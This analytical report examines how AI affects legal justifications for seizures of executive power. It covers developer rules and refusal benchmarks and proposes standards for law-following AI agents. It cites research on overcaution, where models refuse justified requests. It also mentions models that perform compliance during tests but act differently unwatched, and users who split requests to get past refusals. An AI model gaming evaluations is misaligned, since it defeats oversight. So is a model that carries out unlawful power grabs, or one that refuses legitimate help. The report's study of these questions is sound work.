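A lawyer's approval is weak evidence that an order is lawful if the official asked many lawyers to get it, and the public seldom learns how many refused. Suppose that 80 percent of lawyers would approve a lawful order and 2 percent would approve an unlawful one. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that an order is lawful should become about 98 percent confident after learning that one randomly chosen lawyer approved it. But if the official asked a hundred lawyers and revealed only that at least one approved, that person should be only about 54 percent confident, because a hundred lawyers would usually include at least one who would approve an unlawful order.

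Real lawyers' answers aren't independent, because they study the same precedents and hear about each other's refusals, so a long search is less productive than the formula implies. But officials don't choose lawyers at random. If a president asks only lawyers known for broad views of presidential power, each might have a 30 percent chance of agreeing, and the formula would then give a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten agrees. A long search is also risky, since every lawyer who refuses has heard about the plan and may talk.

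An official can ask an AI model the same question a hundred times in an afternoon without telling any other lawyer. But the answers all come from one model with one training history, so whatever leads it to reject an order the first time will probably do so again. Suppose a model approves one doubtful order in ten a fifth of the time and never approves the other nine, for an average approval rate of 2 percent. Asking it a hundred times about a randomly chosen order would give about a 10 percent chance of at least one approval. With a hundred independent lawyers, each 2 percent likely to approve, the chance would be about 87 percent.

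Rewording the question or switching to another company's model makes the answers more varied, and models are sensitive enough to wording that a persistent official could probably do better than 10 percent. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so drafts from different models may still contain the same mistakes.

An official who only wants a draft legal justification doesn't need to shop around for one, because current models usually write the strongest case for one side on the first attempt when asked. A hundred drafts produced this way are no better evidence that an order is lawful than a single draft.

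### Why a signature still matters

An unsigned draft lacks most of what makes a legal opinion useful to an official. An OLC opinion binds agencies because OLC issued it, not because of its reasoning. A soldier who killed people in reliance on an unsigned AI memo would also have a weak due process defense, because a chatbot has no authority to give advice on the government's behalf.

Courts also want a person to answer for legal arguments. Speaking with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein predicted that courts would probably keep requiring a "carbon-based life form" to appear for the United States. The judge in Renfer's case held him responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there.

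AI can reduce the number of people who have to cooperate to produce legal cover. An official who wants it still needs a willing person with the right title, but one may be enough. For example, the head of an office could use AI to write something like the 2002 interrogation memos, then sign it without involving a staff lawyer who might object, resign or leak the plan. This may be AI's most important effect on how easily officials can get legal cover.

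### The penalty for signing

On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department's ethics office disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. The cases went to an internal misconduct unit that can make recommendations to state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) describes both cases. One lawyer filed a brief with invented quotations and then, in the office's view, "knowingly and intentionally" misled the court about it. The description matches Renfer, whom the judge publicly reprimanded and the department reportedly fired in March. The other lawyer violated a protective order by uploading documents to a public AI tool, which the office called reckless.

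A memo with accurate citations and no confidential material would have broken none of these rules, no matter how strained its reasoning was. The referrals therefore give government lawyers a reason to check what AI writes, but little reason to refuse to sign an argument that is merely colorable.

Discipline for government lawyers has also come under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI. The Justice Department's ethics office has shrunk from 29 employees to 16 since Trump returned to office, according to department data that Reuters obtained and The Standard published. The administration fired the office's director and had not named a replacement. Misconduct complaints against department officials rose by more than half in two years, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*.

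The department has also challenged outside discipline. In *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails*, Cummings (2026) described the department's May lawsuit against Washington's disciplinary authorities as part of a broader campaign to disable the city's bar. In March the department had proposed a rule on reviewing state bar complaints against its own lawyers. A comment on the rule published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cited the McDade Amendment, which Congress passed to confirm that the Attorney General cannot exempt department lawyers from the ethical standards that bind other lawyers.

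Not all of these efforts have succeeded. Ed Martin, one of the officials at issue in the lawsuit, had demanded that Georgetown's law school end its diversity programs, De Haan reported. Martin tried to move his disciplinary case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to the local board on November 24, according to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026).

AI could even make signing riskier, because it can leave a record. Investigators learned much of what they know about the 2020 plan from Eastman's and Chesebro's emails. A saved prompt asking for the best legal case for a decision already made could be just as revealing, if a court could obtain it.

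### How governments have used AI to write reasons

The best-documented case of AI-written reasons for a contested government decision involves the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, reviewed grants the agency had awarded under President Biden. According to SDNY Blog, a judge found that DOGE relied heavily on ChatGPT to generate "DEI rationales," or explanations of how a grant was connected to diversity, equity and inclusion. The projects that officials labeled as DEI included *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

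The cuts came to roughly $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had discriminated against the grants because of their viewpoints, and that DOGE officials had no legal authority to direct the terminations. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument."

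ChatGPT let officials attach a reason to each grant with little work. But those reasons concerned the projects' subject matter and did not address whether DOGE had the power to cancel grants, one of the questions on which the government lost. One could call the episode a small power grab, since officials made decisions that the law assigned to others, but AI did not supply its legal basis.

Other uses are more routine. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. FedScoop reported that the Justice Department listed 315 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, up 31 percent in a year, including some in litigation. An agency that drafts a rule with AI may still have to publish it, consider public comments and defend it in court.

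No power grab is publicly known to have rested on a legal justification written by AI. This is limited reassurance, because officials rarely have to say how they drafted a memo and often keep the memo itself secret. Renfer's own superior, the US Attorney, said he first learned of the AI use when Renfer admitted it in court.

### Cheaper rebuttals

AI makes it easier to answer a legal argument as well as to write one. A congressional aide or a journalist could now ask an AI system what an OLC opinion omits and have a useful answer the same day. The opinion on presidential records, for example, omits the Property Clause. *AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda published in May, asks whether AI could help citizens enforce their rights and help Congress draft laws quickly in response to abuses. It also asks whether courts should still defer to the executive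 if AI gives judges comparable expertise.

Critics can rebut a legal argument quickly only if they can read it. AI could not have helped members of Congress answer the opinion on the boat strikes before they were allowed to read it. AI also does little to shorten some of the slowest parts of a lawsuit, such as hearings, appeals and judges' deliberations. O'Keefe and his coauthors worry that these delays will matter more if the government uses AI to act faster than courts can issue orders. They also warn that the government may have more and better AI tools than the people who challenge it.

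Legal memos may also lose value as they become easier to produce. A long, well-written opinion used to show that a competent lawyer had spent time on a question and was willing to defend the answer. If anyone can get one in minutes, a sensible reader will give it less weight and ask who signed it and whether that person has been reliable. A memo alone would then provide less legal cover, but honest advisers could also suffer, because their careful opinions may look much like the ones produced in minutes.

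Judges already discount what the government's lawyers tell them when they stop trusting those lawyers. They normally apply a "presumption of regularity," assuming that officials have followed the rules and acted in good faith. *Federal Judges Chastise Trump's Justice Department for "Unlawful," "Unethical" and "Unseemly" Conduct* (McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) reviews hundreds of cases since January 2025 in which judges criticized Justice Department lawyers. In more than 40 of them, judges explicitly discussed the presumption. A Trump-appointed judge in Rhode Island found that prosecutors had withheld information and misrepresented facts, and blocked their demand for records from a hospital. John Jones, a former federal judge appointed by George W. Bush, said that judges "simply don't believe" what government lawyers tell them.

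The review started from cases in which judges had already criticized the department, so it cannot show how common such distrust is. The department disputes many of the findings and has accused the courts of political hostility. Much of the criticism also concerns facts and candor, and a judge who doubts a lawyer's account of events can still evaluate the legal argument. But many claims of executive power depend on facts that the government supplies, such as whether protesters have made it impossible to enforce the law. A well-written AI brief won't help much if the judge doubts those facts.

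Legal cover is also meant mainly for people inside the government, not for judges. A legal opinion that convinces no court may still reassure an officer who must quickly decide whether to obey an order. If AI makes legal arguments easy to produce, they will therefore probably lose their persuasive force faster in court than inside the government.

### The people who refuse

Willing officials may always have been harder to find than legal arguments. The plan to overturn the 2020 election had plenty of memos but not enough people to carry it out. More memos might have persuaded a few more electors or state legislators, but probably not Pence. AI might help a power grab more by replacing reluctant officials than by writing arguments to persuade them.

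Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could give presidents far more control over the people who work for them. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and many of them delay orders, misread them or quietly resist. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would say "Do this! Do that!" as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein imagines an AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their decisions with it, and White House staff would correct it by having the president review a sample of its answers.

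This kind of control is the last of five ways Rozenshtein expects AI to strengthen presidents. The others are more frequent emergencies, near-total enforcement of the law, government messaging on a huge scale, and military systems too secret and too fast for others to oversee. The first two of these affect legal argument. AI-enabled attacks could give presidents more occasions to claim emergency powers, and the president's own AI systems might help decide what counts as an emergency. If AI could detect every violation of a law, a president could argue that the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" permits or even requires punishing all of them. In both cases AI would change the facts that lawyers argue from, but lawyers could still write the arguments themselves.

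O'Keefe and his coauthors also focus mainly on obedience. Federal employees have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they do break it, and have consciences. An AI agent has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone designs it to. It would also keep secrets by default, so the public might never hear about the kinds of abuses that employees have leaked in the past. They come closest to discussing legal cover when they ask whether the OLC needs reform to keep biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. There they are concerned with what the opinions would permit, regardless of who writes them.

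More obedient subordinates would make legal cover less necessary, not easier to obtain. An AI agent cannot go to prison, so a president who ordered it to attack suspected smugglers' boats would not have to reassure it with a legal opinion. The people who gave the order or deployed the agent would still want legal protection, but there might be far fewer of them.

Goldsmith was skeptical when he and Rozenshtein discussed this in December 2025. His example was the military's second strike on a boat it had hit in September. Trump said he would not have wanted that second strike, but Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's preferences would have made a better decision than the commanders. Rozenshtein agreed that those preferences were unstable, and said AI would be least interesting in such high-profile decisions, where aides already work hard to learn what the president wants. He expected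 it to matter more in routine work, such as scoring asylum applications by a standard that the White House could tighten or relax.

Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that total control was unlikely that soon, but thought even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would be a very big change. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the technical part of Goldsmith's doubt. The institutional part is still reasonable. O'Keefe and his coauthors, who include Rozenshtein, themselves describe government adoption of software as slow and clumsy.

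If Rozenshtein is right about where AI matters most, AI would have been a poor substitute for Pence, because his decision was so public. But a power grab also depends on much routine work. In Seoul, soldiers and police carried out their orders halfheartedly, which helped lawmakers vote in time. AI agents given the office work of a similar plan, such as freezing bank accounts or locking officials out of their email, would not delay it unless someone had designed them to.

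## Should an AI draft the legal case for a contested seizure of power?

A government lawyer asked to write a justification for a power grab can refuse, but an AI system will usually write one unless its developer has trained it not to. Whether it should help depends largely on what the document is for, because a student, a critic and a president's aide might all ask for the same argument.

### Five requests about one order

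Suppose a president who expects to lose an election postpones it by 90 days, citing an emergency statute that permits "necessary measures." People might then ask an AI system for five kinds of help.

| Request | Example prompt | Who might send it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an argument | "Why do some lawyers think the emergency statute lets the president postpone the election?" | A voter or journalist |
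| Argue a side | "I have the president's side in moot court. Write the strongest brief that the postponement is lawful." | A student, or a lawyer in the real case |
| Advise candidly | "I'm counsel to the election commission. Is the postponement lawful, and how sure are you?" | An official deciding whether to comply |
| Write an opinion to authorize the action | "Write an opinion for the attorney general to sign, concluding that the postponement is lawful. It goes to every county tonight." | A presidential aide |
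| Carry out the action | "Cancel the ballot printing and lock county staff out of the voter rolls." | An official with an AI agent |

The first four answers could share many paragraphs, but their readers would use them differently. A judge expects the other side to answer a brief, while a county clerk who receives the attorney general's opinion will assume a lawyer has already weighed both sides.

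Government lawyers often write opinions that authorize an action, and doing so isn't wrong in itself. The aide's prompt is a problem because it fixes the conclusion in advance and asks for a document that looks like impartial advice. Carrying out the order is a separate problem, since the AI would need a standard for deciding whether the order is lawful.

### What lawyers' rules would allow

One starting point is Rule 3.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which lets an advocate make any argument that is not frivolous. By analogy, an AI could write the moot court brief, or a real brief for the president's lawyers, even if it thought the president would lose.

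Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer acting as an adviser to use "independent professional judgment" and give candid advice, which may cover moral and political considerations as well as law. An AI that followed this rule would tell both the election commission's counsel and the president's aide that the statute doesn't mention elections and that the postponement is probably unlawful.

Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer from helping a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. But the lawyer may discuss the legal consequences of any plan and help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means.

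These rules may prohibit only some of the drafting. Rule 1.2(d) could cover a certificate that falsely describes the losing candidate's electors as duly elected, since that may be fraud. It might not cover the opinion on postponing the election. The postponement could violate the constitution without being a crime. Even if it were a crime, it would be hard to show that the lawyer *knew* this if a colorable argument supported the postponement.

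The duty of candor also has a gap, because the adviser owes it to the client rather than to everyone who reads the opinion. A lawyer could tell the president privately that the argument is weak, then write a confident opinion to persuade the county clerks. Another rule forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law to third parties, but a one-sided argument can mislead readers without containing a false sentence.

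### Where the analogy fails

Lawyers can lose their licenses for this kind of work, as John Eastman did. Because an AI has no license, any restraint on it has to come from its developer or the person who signs its work.

A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, but one AI model can write for the president and the president's challengers at the same time. This gives both sides equal help, but it also means that a developer's choice about how the model answers a prompt applies to everyone who sends it. Suppose a thousand people ask for the president's best argument and ten of them work for the president. Refusing them all would deny help to 990 people in order to inconvenience ten who already have lawyers. Refusal is easier to justify when the request is for an opinion ready for the attorney general's signature, because a novelist or student who asks for one would lose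 little by getting a clearly labeled argument instead.

An AI also often can't tell how someone will use a draft. A lawyer can question the client, check the answers and resign if the work turns out to serve a bad purpose. A chatbot may receive only one message. The aide could pretend to be a student, or divide the opinion into harmless-looking research questions and ask each in a new conversation. But an AI working as an agent inside a government office, with access to the office's email and files, might have more information about the plan than an outside lawyer would.

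### The case for helping

People accused of terrible things are entitled to a lawyer, and under the Model Rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views. Disputed claims of power also deserve a hearing because some are correct, such as the one behind the Iran hostage deal. An AI that refused to argue for all contested actions would have refused to defend that deal.

Opponents of a power grab need the legal argument for it as much as its supporters do. Greg Jacob rejected Eastman's theory only after studying it closely. A journalist or judge who wants to rebut the case for postponing the election must first see the strongest version of it.

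Refusal also favors people who already have lawyers. The president has thousands, while a county clerk who receives the order at night may have none. If the clerk keeps printing ballots, that action is also contested, and the clerk will need someone to write the legal case for it.

### The case for refusing or limiting help

The main argument for refusing is that AI can replace staff lawyers who are reluctant to write the opinion. A model that also declines restores some of the protection their reluctance would have provided. This protection matters most when courts can't undo the harm, which may be the case once an election date has passed.

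One company's refusal won't stop a determined official, who can switch to another model or write the opinion without AI. Refusal might still delay the official by a few hours or days, which can matter in a plan with a deadline. That possible delay is a reason to refuse mainly when the request is for an opinion meant to authorize the action or for help carrying it out. It is little reason to refuse the voter, the student or the election commission's counsel.

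### Drafting with the opposing argument

A model could also write the argument, add the strongest reply to it and state how confident it is in the conclusion. This would help an official who sincerely wants to know the law, but one who wants only legal cover could delete the reply in seconds, and the county clerks would never see it. If investigators found the original, though, the official who deleted the reply would have trouble claiming to have reasonably relied on the advice.

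Stating a confidence level could do harm, because models are often overconfident and an official could quote "60 percent likely to be lawful" as if it were an approval. Describing the weaknesses in words is safer than giving a number that nobody has checked. The additions are unnecessary in a moot court brief because everyone knows the author is arguing for one side.

The best compromise is probably for the model to refuse only to write an opinion whose conclusion contradicts its own analysis, and to offer either a candid opinion or a brief labeled as advocacy. The president would still get the argument, without the false appearance of impartial advice. This would be a modest safeguard, because the aide could remove the label from the brief, but it would barely inconvenience honest users.

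### What the developers' rules require

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, the constitution tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways," even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to an employee refusing to violate antitrust law and a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

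The employee refuses to break the law, but the soldier might be right to refuse even if a government lawyer had approved the order. The constitution's test is whether the concentration of power is legitimate, so a colorable argument that the postponement is legal would not be enough to justify helping with it. It is harder to say what counts as helping. Explaining the president's argument to a voter surely doesn't, writing the opinion for the attorney general probably does, and drafting a brief for the president's lawyers falls somewhere in between.

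In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes," which seems to cover postponing an election to stay in power. But the detailed limits on what models may do don't mention coups or power grabs. The most relevant one requires models to refuse to facilitate "illicit behavior," including by improving a user's existing plan.

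That rule depends heavily on what the user reveals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants help building one. By the same logic, a model should refuse an aide who admits that the postponement is illegal and wants an opinion to hide its illegality. But an aide who claims the postponement is legal and can cite a colorable argument has shown no obvious illicit intent.

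OpenAI tells its models to assume the best when a user's intent is unclear. It also tells them never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, although a careful lawyer might. The rule spares innocent people from questioning, and a dishonest aide could lie anyway. A model could still ask who will read the document so that it can write for that audience.

Several other rules in the Model Spec bear on the five requests:

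- Models should generally argue for any position on request. OpenAI's examples include an argument that Stalin was a good leader, so the moot court brief would be acceptable.
- On legal questions, models should by default give information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. This suits most users, but the election commission's counsel *is* a professional and needs a clear answer. An agency that builds its own tool on OpenAI's models can override the default.
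- Models must not write material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people. This might cover memos that exploit each reluctant official's fears, though an ordinary legal memo would be hard to classify that way.
- Models must not act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model that discovered a plan to postpone the election illegally could refuse to help, but could not report the plan on its own initiative.

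OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because doing so would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is a reasonable worry about a company whose products so many people use. But a rule against illicit behavior works best when the illegality is clear, and officials who seek legal cover benefit from making it unclear. Anthropic's rule can cover those cases, but it requires a model to judge legitimacy, which people also dispute.

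The Model Spec's revisions since October 2025 don't seem to have changed this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 on teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities, along with some small unspecified changes. None of the listed changes concerns power or legality. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published company principles that oppose concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Those principles describe the company's aims and don't cover how a model should answer the president's aide.

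Models don't always follow their developers' rules, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, all now old, against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice, which includes legal advice.

### How often models refuse to shift power

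*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, would help users gain power or take it from others. It used 576 requests set in contexts such as work, government and fiction, plus 192 control requests that shifted no power but gave models some other reason to refuse, such as asking for dark fiction.

| Type of request | Refused |
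|---|---|
| Self-empowerment: the user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment: someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing: the user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Power grabbing from an individual | 13.8% |
| Power grabbing from a society | 41.3% |
| Control: no power shifts | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often among the three power-shifting types. The refusal rate for power grabbing was about six percentage points higher than the other two rates combined. The models therefore seem to respond to the taking of power itself, and to refuse more often when a whole society would lose power.

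It is less clear whether the models refuse often enough. Martorell and colleagues define power grabbing broadly enough to include seeking a promotion that would displace one's boss, so a low refusal rate for taking power from individuals may be sensible. The models refused just over two-fifths of the requests to take power from a society, but those requests named no method, and a user might have had a lawful one in mind.

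PowerBench doesn't test legal drafting. None of its users asked for a legal opinion to justify an order, and Martorell and colleagues excluded harmful or illegal methods. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusals on average in a preliminary test of eight models. They counted partial help as help, but they recorded only the first reply, so persistent users might get more.

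The models' overall refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent, which suggests that if one model refused to help an aide, the aide could often find another that would. Models that refused many requests to shift power also tended to refuse many control requests, so much of the difference between models seems to reflect general caution rather than a particular concern about power.

### Refusing too much

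General caution has a drawback when the rule someone wants to break is indefensible. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested this in *Blind Refusal* (2026) with 1,290 invented cases. Most involved a rule that was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly, or deserved an exception. The rest were controls with a fair rule. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

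Across 18 model versions from seven families, models gave no usable help in 75.4 percent of cases where the user had a good reason to break a rule. Even when the request didn't call for information that other people could use to cause harm, the models failed to help 59.6 percent of the time. In more than half of the replies that gave no help, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

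Making models more willing to help everyone would not fix this. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the justified requests, but also with 33.5 percent of requests to evade fair rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only about 8 to 11 percent of the justified requests.

The headline figure probably overstates the problem. Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative but did not help the user evade the rule, even though a legal alternative is sometimes the best advice. They also excluded requests to draft a complaint or consult a lawyer, and cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule. Their results therefore offer little evidence about how models handle legal drafting or disputed orders.

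They do show the danger of training a model simply to side with existing rules, since people who seize power make rules too. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, the army banned the National Assembly's activities. A lawmaker who asked an AI how to get past the soldiers into the building would have been asking for help breaking that ban. The models in this study were most helpful when the authority behind a rule was illegitimate, but even then they gave usable help only about a third of the time.

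## When an AI must judge legality, is a colorable argument enough?

An AI agent that receives an order to stop printing ballots for a postponed election needs a way to decide whether the order is lawful. If a colorable argument were enough, the agent would hardly ever refuse, since it could write one itself in minutes. Under a stricter standard, it would refuse more unlawful orders, but also some lawful ones.

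### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They want the law to require this design, at least for some government work. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen," which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the person they serve. A henchman would avoid many crimes, much as a drug smuggler avoids speeding, but would commit one that was profitable and hard to detect.

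O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who insulted a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under current US law, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant civil rights statute makes only a "person" liable, the state may be immune, and the agent would have deceived the medical staff. Because lawsuits would do so little to deter such an agent, O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to deploy only agents that have been shown to follow the law.

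A preliminary difficulty is that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares saying that AI agents should follow the law to saying that cows should. Courts could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe prefers to impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights, because agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or talking to hundreds of people at once. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this is legally feasible, since Spain and the United Kingdom already impose duties on investment funds that are not legal persons.

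O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about murder and constitutional violations than about jaywalking, and they are open to letting agents take some legal risks. Their proposal therefore does not require perfect obedience to every law. They do not settle how an agent should decide what the law requires.

### Good faith or rationalization

Their one condition is that there must be some way to tell whether an agent is making "a good faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation" of the law or merely offering a rationalization. This condition covers both the interpretation and how the agent arrived at it. If the agent at the election commission generates fifty readings of "necessary measures" and adopts the only one that lets it obey, it has chosen that reading for its result, even if the reading is reasonable.

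One way to test for good faith is to change facts that should make no legal difference. Greg Jacob did this when he asked John Eastman whether Al Gore could have rejected electors in 2000. A tester could give an AI agent the same order from a president of the other party, or tell it that its principal hopes the order is illegal. If the agent's legal conclusion changes, it was not following the law in good faith.

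An agent could pass such a test through what Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance," learning to look law-abiding during evaluations but acting differently when oversight weakens. Experiments have found that capable models can recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Hernandez Delgado therefore doubts that making AI follow the law is technically easier than making it follow human values. This problem would affect any standard of legality, because a standard is useful only if the agent actually applies it.

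### Colorable and reasonable arguments

The most permissive standard would let an agent act whenever a colorable argument supports the order. But an agent about to cancel a print run has no opponent to answer the argument and no judge to rule on it. The standard would also restrain more capable agents less, because they would find more arguments. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to make the "maximum profit legally" would find new legal "hacks," some beyond human comprehension. An agent looking for ways to carry out a president's orders might find similar hacks in emergency statutes.

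A stricter standard would require a reasonable argument, one that still seems credible after the agent has considered the best replies. This is close to the legal standard for soldiers, who must refuse only patently illegal orders. It would also leave most disputed questions to people, which would appeal to anyone who doesn't trust an AI's legal judgment.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can judge reasonableness in other settings. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a study in which people and models judged whether someone was negligent. Both gave more weight to how common a safety precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. But matching people's views about careless conduct is different from judging whether a reading of the Constitution is reasonable. Lawyers' views of what is reasonable also change when a major political party supports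 an argument, as the birthright citizenship dispute showed.

The standard's main weakness is that opposite readings of a law can both be reasonable. One president could order an AI agent to spend a disputed sum, the next could order it to withhold the same sum, and the agent might obey both. In close cases, the person giving the orders would in effect decide what the law was.

### The agent's best view

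Alternatively, an agent could act only if it thinks the best view of the law permits the act. Former OLC lawyers asked much the same of their successors in 2004. A clever argument for the order would no longer be enough, because the agent would also have to find it stronger than the arguments against it.

But the agent might be wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions," and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. The law also may not have a best answer in some cases. And when there are several possible readings, even the best one can be more likely wrong than right, as in Rothman's tax example.

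Someone would also have to choose the agent's method of interpretation. One question in the workshop proceedings published by Lawfare is whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who focuses on a law's words, or a purposivist, who gives more weight to its aims. A textualist agent would notice that the emergency statute doesn't mention elections, while a purposivist one might consider whether people could vote safely during the emergency. A judge who favors one method affects the cases in one courtroom, but a developer's choice could affect every agency that uses the model.

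### Predicting the courts

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitive for an agent to predict how a court would rule. Courts have the authority to settle legal disputes, and predicting their rulings would make an agent set aside any odd legal views of its own.

The biggest limit they see is that many rules binding the executive branch will probably never come before a court. An agent could ask how judges *would* rule if they had to decide, but it would have few decisions to learn from. It would also have to distinguish a court approving an act from one declining to hear the case. Eastman expected judges to stay out of the dispute over his plan, but that would not have made the plan lawful.

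When an agent predicts how a court would rule, it must not count the possibility that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to issue a pardon, because none of these affects whether the act is legal. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a court with all the evidence would find an order unlawful, and hiding one document would cut that to 30 percent. The agent should still use 80 percent.

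O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the "*Erie* guess," named after a 1938 Supreme Court case. When a federal court must apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge making such a prediction could not properly rely on a belief that the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe.

A harder question is whether an agent may consider judges' politics. An accurate forecast probably would, but the same order might then count as lawful before one panel and unlawful before another. The agent also has to know which ruling to predict. In the dispute over the National Guard in Los Angeles, the government won its first appeal under a deferential test but eventually lost. An agent should try to predict the final judgment on the merits, since an interim ruling may mean only that a colorable claim was enough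 at that stage.

Models may also not yet be able to predict court decisions well. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, even the largest commercial models often picked the losing side in close appeals. Newer models may do better, but judicial opinions are imperfect material for them to learn from. According to the proceedings in Lawfare, judges often omit some of the reasoning that led to their decisions.

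### A threshold that rises with the stakes

An agent could also demand more confidence when a mistake would do more damage. Let *p* be the probability that an act is lawful, *B* the benefit of acting if it is lawful, and *L* the loss from acting if it is unlawful. Not acting counts as zero. The expected value of acting is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, so the agent should act only if

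*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If an unlawful act would do nine times as much harm as a lawful one would do good, then *L* = 9*B* and the threshold is 90 percent. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

Irreversible acts need a higher threshold because a later ruling can't undo their harm. Suppose an unlawful order would do harm worth 9*B* if it stayed in force permanently. If a court could undo part of that harm, *L* is only the harm that would remain.

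| Share of the harm a court could undo | Remaining loss, *L* | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9*B* | 90% |
| Two-thirds | 3*B* | 75% |
| Eight-ninths | *B* | 50% |

The government can therefore lower the threshold by making its order easier to reverse. For example, it could promise automatic refunds of a disputed tax or keep a dismissed official's post open until a court rules.

If the agent can wait for a ruling, *B* should include only the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose a policy is worth 100 in total, waiting a week for a ruling would reduce that by 5, and the loss if the policy is unlawful is 20. An agent that used 100 for *B* would act if it were only 17 percent confident that the policy was lawful. With the correct figure of 5, it would need to be 80 percent confident.

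Caution can also cause harm. The workshop participants discussed autonomous weapons, which could kill civilians if their legal standards were too loose. But a weapon that wrongly refused to fire on a lawful target could endanger the allied troops who depended on it. *B* can therefore be as large as *L*, so always requiring near-certainty would be a mistake.

The formula is easy to abuse because officials can exaggerate the benefit. During the attack on the Capitol, Eastman told Jacob that the Constitution was "being shredded." An agent that accepted such a claim and set *B* at ten times *L* would need only 9 percent confidence. The agent should estimate the stakes itself, or take an estimate from someone with no interest in the outcome. *L* must also cover harm to everyone, including the damage of breaking a constitutional rule, rather than only the penalty the agent's principal might face,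 discounted by the chance of getting caught.

When *L* is small, the formula would let an agent do things that are probably illegal. A law-following agent should therefore require a minimum probability that an act is lawful, such as better than even, however good the act might be. If it acted below that minimum, it would be treating illegality as a drawback that enough benefit could outweigh.

### Waiting for a ruling

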